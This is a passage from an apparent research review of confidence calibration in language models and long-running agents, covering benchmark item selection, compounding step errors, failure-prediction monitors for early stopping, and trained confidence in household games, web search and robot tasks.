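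According to Scale Labs, the Center for AI Safety also updates a separate version, HLE-Rolling, in which harder questions have replaced some easy ones. If its maintainers judge difficulty by how current models perform, the selection of questions will no longer be independent of those models.

### Misleading details in an economics exam

A researcher can add a misleading detail to an ordinary question instead of selecting misleading questions. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding a short passage that looked relevant but left the answer unchanged. Thirty-eight models answered both versions, with and without a request for an explanation, five times each. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models that can't reason.

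In separate runs, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Akimitsu divided the results into four groups by the rating that each model gave the original version:

| Model's own rating | Correct, original version | Correct, with passage | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest group | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 26% |
| Second group | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 21% |
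| Third group | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 17% |
| Hardest group | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 16% |

The passage hurt performance most on problems the models had rated easy. Part of this trend arises because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse on it. Models never solved 42% of the problems they rated hardest, compared with 14% of those they rated easiest. When Akimitsu left out problems that a model solved less than a fifth of the time, the trend was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

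The models also rated the misleading versions 0.18 points easier than the originals. This difference could be due to chance, but they clearly did not rate the misleading versions harder. This supports the central claim of the item-selection theory, that misleading details can lower accuracy without making a question seem harder. The models rated difficulty but never stated their confidence in an answer, so the experiment didn't measure overconfidence directly, despite the paper's title.

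### How much of agents' overconfidence is difficulty?

Kaddour and colleagues chose their coding tasks at random, but from a hard benchmark on which leading models succeed only 23% to 44% of the time. We can estimate the effect of this difficulty by checking how overconfident models are on quizzes with similar success rates.

LifeEval gives a low estimate. A straight line between its narrowest and widest ranges gives

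Expected confidence = 34.2% + 0.56 × (success rate − 9.6%)

The table compares the agents' estimates, made from finished patches, with this line.

| Model | Succeeded | Estimated | Gap | Gap expected from LifeEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 38 points | 13 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 55 points | 19 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 34 points | 17 points |

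By this estimate, difficulty accounts for a third to a half of the gap. Even at LifeEval's hardest level, where the chance of success was 9.6%, the gap of 24.6 points was smaller than any of the agents' gaps.

Results on other quizzes suggest that difficulty could account for all of it. The seven models that struggled with the logic puzzles got 37% right and were overconfident by 41 percentage points. GPT-4o got 31% of its SimpleQA questions right and was overconfident by 56 points.

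These estimates may differ because a model can tell from a LifeEval question how hard it is. Guessing an age of death to within a year is clearly harder than guessing it to within 20. The difficulty of a logic puzzle or a software fault may not be apparent until an attempt fails. If this explains the difference, logic puzzles are a better guide than LifeEval to calibration on coding tasks, and long tasks may add little overconfidence beyond what equally hard puzzles produce.

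Both comparisons are only suggestive, because they involve different models and prompts. Michael and colleagues tested an older group that included several weak chat models, and the reasoning models alone would give a smaller expected gap. In LifeEval, a model gave its guess and confidence in one reply, whereas a separate copy of the model reviewed each agent's patch. Prompt changes can move confidence by 10 points or more, as the tests of models' own answers showed.

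Some evidence from the agent studies suggests that random error isn't the whole cause. Across all of Kaddour and colleagues' experiments combined, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. Random error that pulled estimates towards the middle would not put most of the estimates for failed attempts at 70% or higher. A model could produce this pattern if it rated most tasks as manageable and failed to identify the hard ones.

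The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues comes closest to controlling difficulty, because each model could complete half of the contracts. Every model's average estimate was still above 50%. The limits of a 0% to 100% scale shouldn't push estimates upwards when the true rate is 50%, so this result is better evidence of real overconfidence. But for most models, the contracts they couldn't complete were problems that every model had failed, and Humanity's Last Exam uses the same kind of filter.

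### A study that could separate the causes

None of these studies used the same confidence prompt to test the same models on quiz questions and agent tasks with equal success rates. To do so, researchers would draw at random from two defined populations, such as all the questions users asked a reference service in one month and all the bugs developers fixed in a set of programs that month.

If models get 90% of the quiz questions right and 30% of the agent tasks, matching the success rates by picking out quiz questions that the models fail would recreate the filter. Researchers would instead need to find whole populations of questions and tasks with similar success rates, as Juslin and colleagues did when they compared equally hard sets of questions for people.

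An average success rate of 30% can also come from different mixtures of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats a benchmark as a sample from a population of tasks, each with its own probability of success for a given agent. If every task has a 30% chance, a calibrated agent should estimate its chance of success at 30% each time. If three tasks in ten are certain to succeed and the rest are impossible, an agent that could tell them apart would estimate 100% or 0%. Repeated attempts at each task would show which mixture a benchmark contains, but finding out whether the result holds for the whole population would require a larger sample of tasks.

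Repeated attempts would also let researchers apply the split-sample correction that psychologists used on human quizzes. With one scored attempt at each question or task, they would need roughly 330 quiz questions and 330 agent tasks to reliably detect a 10-point difference in overconfidence at a success rate near 30%. With 32 attempts at each agent task, as in the study by Suvarna and colleagues, and up to 15 minutes per attempt, the agent tasks would take up to 2,640 hours for each model.

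## Confidence during long tasks, 2026

The steps of a long task resemble quiz questions: there are many of them, and each is quick to check. It would be convenient if an agent that was well calibrated on its steps were also well calibrated on the whole task. The simplest way to get from one to the other is multiplication. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, and the agent never repairs a mistake, then it completes a task of t steps with probability

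P(success) = pᵗ

Suppose an agent reports 99% confidence at every step of a 50-step task but is right 98% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on the steps is only 0.01, which would be excellent on any quiz. But multiplying its confidence figures gives a 60.5% chance of completing the task, 24 points above its actual chance of 36.4%.

The same formula gives the task length H at which the success rate falls to s:

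H = ln s / ln p

If errors are independent and never corrected, an agent that gets 98% of steps right completes half of its tasks when they are about 34 steps long. At 99%, it completes half of its tasks when they are about 69 steps long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible, but it also found that real models' accuracy changes during a task and that they may correct their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption.

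### Repairs and related failures

Suppose the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes. The formula becomes

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ᵗ

If an agent with 98% accuracy per step repairs half its mistakes, its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 61%. Measured repair rates can be much lower. *ReflectPO* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to check the work of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks that required many tool calls. Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps. At that rate, the chance of completing 50 steps would be 44%.

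Correcting mistakes also uses up an agent's limited steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports on two small open models playing text-based household games with a limit of 50 steps. A planning program calculated the agent's distance from the goal after each step, and a step counted as wrong if it increased that distance. After their first wrong step, the agents got back to where they had been in about 60% of attempts, but went on to finish the task in no more than 10%. Their average confidence in that first wrong step was about 85%.

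Failures at different steps are also related. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and the correlation between their outcomes, ρ, is 0.5, both succeed in 85.5% of attempts, compared with 81% if they were independent. Positive correlation concentrates errors in fewer attempts, so more attempts have none. This happened in the household games. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of making no wrong step, but the measured figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the calculation gives 14%, but the measured figure was 27%.

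Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an attempt in which one mistake ruined everything after it. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting is reasonable after asking the right person, so checking each turn by itself might have found little wrong.

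Wang and colleagues had Claude trace the first fault in 95 failed attempts by teams of agents. The fault typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the attempts, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the task failed, but in most of those attempts no agent acted on it. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

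Errors don't have to accumulate if something catches them at each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that divides a task into the smallest possible parts, so that a correct answer to each part is more likely than any particular wrong one. Under the first formula, an agent would need an error rate below one in a million to have even a 50% chance of finishing a million-step task. But the method requires a task that can be divided this way, and a research project or a program redesign usually can't be.

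### Opposite errors about steps and tasks

In the household games, the agents stated their confidence in each action and, separately, in completing the task. By the last ten steps, they were underconfident about their actions but overconfident about the task. Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident about its actions throughout, by 23 points in the first ten steps and 31 points in the last ten. Its confidence in completing the task was 12 points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. The other model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also underconfident about its actions, but its overconfidence about the task rose from 30 to 83 points.

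Part of this rise occurs because successful attempts tend to finish early, so most attempts that reach step 45 fail. An agent that kept the same estimate throughout would therefore become more overconfident with every step. A formula that used only the step number predicted success far better than Qwen's own estimates did (AUROC 0.76 against 0.53).

Averaging over a whole attempt can hide such errors. In a shorter test, an agent looked up facts in up to six steps, and researchers corrected its estimates with a single formula fitted to all the steps. The ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but the overconfidence in the last steps hardly changed.

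### Confidence during web research

*Last Step Matters*, from August 2026, tracked models' confidence during longer attempts. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answered questions by searching the web and reading pages. The questions came from BrowseComp, whose answers are deliberately hard to find, from its Chinese counterpart, and from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model tried every question eight times and could use its tools up to 80 times per attempt. Attempts averaged 14 to 32 steps, depending on the question set. Each time a model used a tool, it also rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

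| | Halfway | At completion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 77.05% | 64.99% |
| Success rate | 30.77% | 30.77% |
| ECE | 0.4629 | 0.3422 |
| AUROC | about 0.60 | 0.85 |

At both points the ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and the success rate, so the models were overconfident at every level of confidence. By the end they could tell right answers from wrong ones well, but their probabilities were still 34 points too high on average. Most of the improvement in AUROC came at the very end, and it was still below 0.70 when the models were 90% of the way through. Neither measures based on token probabilities nor formulas that combined several measures did better during the search.

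The halfway calibration figure is hard to interpret because the prompt in the main experiments asked how likely the next action was to find useful information. A search can have a 77% chance of being useful even when the final answer has a 31% chance of being right. Two other prompts, tested on one model, asked for the probability that the current line of search would lead to the right answer. The AUROC followed the same pattern, staying weak until late and then rising sharply. So the poor ranking doesn't depend on the original wording, but it is less clear how overconfident the models were about the task itself.

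None of the three prompts asked how likely the agent was to succeed by whatever route it ended up taking, which matters because the agents often changed direction. On BrowseComp, 87% of attempts included at least one change, and the average was 8.5. One agent, looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador, first searched for ambassadors and then for Nobel laureates' schools. Its confidence in the first search was little guide to whether the second would work. On BrowseComp questions of medium difficulty, GLM-4.7's confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 just before its last change of direction and 0.82 five steps after it. The later measurement was also closer to the end of the attempt, so the change of direction may not fully explain the improvement.

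Confidence was more informative during command-line work. Three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through such tasks. The paper suggests this is because commands change files, which constrains what an agent can do next, whereas an agent can abandon a search without lasting effects. But in the programming tests by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates halfway through were only slightly better than chance for two of the three models, so the finding may not extend to all coding.

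### Stopping a failing attempt

An agent that could recognize a failing attempt halfway through could skip the remaining half of the work. *Last Step Matters* reports how well it would work to predict failure whenever confidence is below a fixed level. On average, 62% of attempts failed, so the table converts the reported rates into approximate counts for 62 failures and 38 successes.

| Rule | Failures identified | Successes wrongly identified as failures |
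|---|---|---|
| Halfway, confidence below 80% | 38 of 62 | 18 of 38 |
| Halfway, confidence below 90% | 60 of 62 | 33 of 38 |
| At completion, below 80% | 29 of 62 | 2 of 38 |
| At completion, below 90% | 47 of 62 | 6 of 38 |

Stopping at the halfway point would therefore lose about half of the successes under the first rule and most of them under the second. The rules work much better at the end, but by then the agent has already done the work. Restarting can still help. Agents that finished with low confidence and restarted with a warning that their previous answer was probably wrong got more questions right than agents that paused to rethink in the middle, for a similar number of steps.

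Stopping early requires such good information because an attempt already underway needs fewer steps to finish than a new one. Suppose every attempt takes the same number of steps and a fresh attempt succeeds with probability s. Halfway through, finishing the current attempt takes half as many steps as a new one, so continuing is worthwhile unless its chance of success has fallen below s/2. With a success rate of 31%, a monitor has to find attempts whose chances are below about 15%. Recalibration would help set that threshold correctly, but it can't identify the attempts that fall below it.

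Some studies report useful savings from early stopping. In *BAGEN* (2026), agents stopped when they predicted that they could not finish within their budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the text that models would have generated in failed attempts, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Agents may find it easier to predict whether their remaining budget is enough than whether their final result will be right.

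In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models to estimate an agent's chance of failure from its three most recent actions. On one set of programming tasks, their monitor stopped 6 of the 119 attempts that would have failed and 3 of the 306 that would have succeeded, which reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On a harder set, it reduced that cost by 24% but stopped 40 of the 144 attempts that would have succeeded. That trade-off is worthwhile for someone with a long list of interchangeable tasks, but not for someone who needs a particular task done.

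Stopping can also throw away useful work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) cites an analysis in which 55% of failed programming attempts had stayed close to an approach known to work. Its method therefore keeps the agent's code changes when starting a new attempt.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A monitor can predict failure well without using any information about the attempt in progress. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% chance, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. But because it gives all ten attempts at a task the same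 figure, its AUROC within either task is 0.5.

Studies usually calculate AUROC over all tasks together. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.9% of the pairs of a successful and a failed attempt came from different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. Within a task, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. When the researchers replayed the attempts with a fixed computing budget, stopping early was worthwhile only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

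This helps explain how StopLoss could save money with fairly weak predictions, because a monitor can lower the cost per solved task just by giving up on hard tasks. The distinction also matters for *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which predicted failure from a model's internal activations after the first round of a task. So little has happened by then that the prediction may mostly reflect the task's difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that predictors of this type were also weak within a task early on.

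### Training confidence on the final outcome

Hathidara's October 2026 study of trained confidence, which used the household games, measured these effects separately. In each of 120 training rounds, the agent attempted four games six times each. At every step it chose an action and stated the probability that the attempt would succeed. The Brier reward described earlier compared each probability with the final result, which could come dozens of steps later. The agent was also rewarded for succeeding.

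Hathidara trained four versions of the agent with slightly different rewards. On new games, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. An agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format had an ECE of 0.43. Success rates changed little, from 20.1% of attempts for the untrained agent to between 18.9% and 20.3% for the trained ones.

Much of the fall in ECE came from learning how rare success was. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that said 5.7% every time would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054. By this measure, the trained agents ranged from no better than a constant forecast to only slightly better.

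To find out what else the agent had learned, Hathidara distinguished three things its confidence might reflect: how easy the game is, how well this attempt is going, and how far along it is. The step number alone had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps but 0.50 over the first three, so looking only at those three nearly removes the influence of the step number. Comparing attempts at the same game removes the influence of difficulty.

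| Comparison | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Average confidence for each game, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Attempts at the same game, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Attempts at the same game, at the same step | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

Training clearly improved only the ability to recognize difficult games, and this gain was present at the first step, before the game had responded to any of the agent's actions. Training did not detectably improve the ranking of attempts at the same game. This second result is uncertain because the comparison can only use games at which the agent both succeeded and failed, and the untrained agent had done so at only 20 of the 128 test games.

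The results were more hopeful in a second set of games. In the first three steps, training improved the ranking of attempts at the same game from slightly below chance to about chance, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt. Hathidara could not establish whether the calibration reward had caused the early gain.

### Robots that are sure of their next movement

For robots, calibration was best in the middle of a task. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In simulation, the robots attempted tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, with 500 trials for each set of tasks. Calibration improved sharply until about halfway through, then levelled off or worsened, in some cases becoming nearly as bad as at the start. The difference in confidence between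 successful and failed trials was also largest around the middle.

Zollo and Zemel used the average probability that a model gave to its chosen movement as its confidence, rather than a forecast of success, and checked whether it matched the success rate. Early in a trial, low probabilities may indicate an unfamiliar scene, which makes failure more likely. Late in a trial, the probabilities may be unrelated to the chance of success. For example, a model may still give the next arm movement a high probability after the robot has knocked the bottle over. Averaging the probabilities over all steps so far improved the Brier score but generally worsened the ECE, because it separated failures from successes better but left confidence far too high in the trials that failed.

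Robots and web-research agents probably showed opposite patterns because their confidence figures referred to different things. At the end of a search, the agent has an answer and can judge whether the evidence supports it, while the robot's last figure still concerns only a movement. In both studies, researchers also waited until an attempt had finished to calculate how far along it had been at each point. A user watching an agent at step 20 doesn't know whether that is halfway or nearly the end, so a rule such as "trust the figure at the halfway point" is hard to apply.

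### Work that lasts for days

A task with 50 moves in a household game or 80 uses of a search tool is still short compared with a project that takes a person a week. Some tests of agents are longer. Wang and colleagues mention RE-Bench, which allows up to eight hours per attempt, and a simulated vending business in which a single run can exceed 20 million tokens. These tests measure what agents can achieve, but not whether the agents can predict it.

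Measuring calibration on such work takes a long time because each attempt supplies only one outcome. An agent that states its confidence at each of 1,000 steps produces 1,000 figures, but they all concern the same success or failure. If n attempts receive about the same confidence and a share a of them succeed, the standard error of that share is

√[a(1 − a) / n]

When the success rate is near 50%, researchers need about 100 attempts to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, and those attempts test only one level of confidence. One hundred attempts take 800 hours of running time if each lasts eight hours, and 500 days if each lasts five days. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost, and the results still arrive too late to correct any estimate made during the attempts.

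The shorter tests can't fully replace this evidence. The household games end after 50 steps, have one clear goal and start afresh each time. In a project lasting days, requirements can change, other people's work can interfere, and an early mistake may stay hidden for much longer, but an agent also has more time to find and repair its mistakes. Some of these differences lower the chance of success and others raise it, so overconfidence measured at step 50 of a game doesn't reliably estimate overconfidence on the third day of a project.
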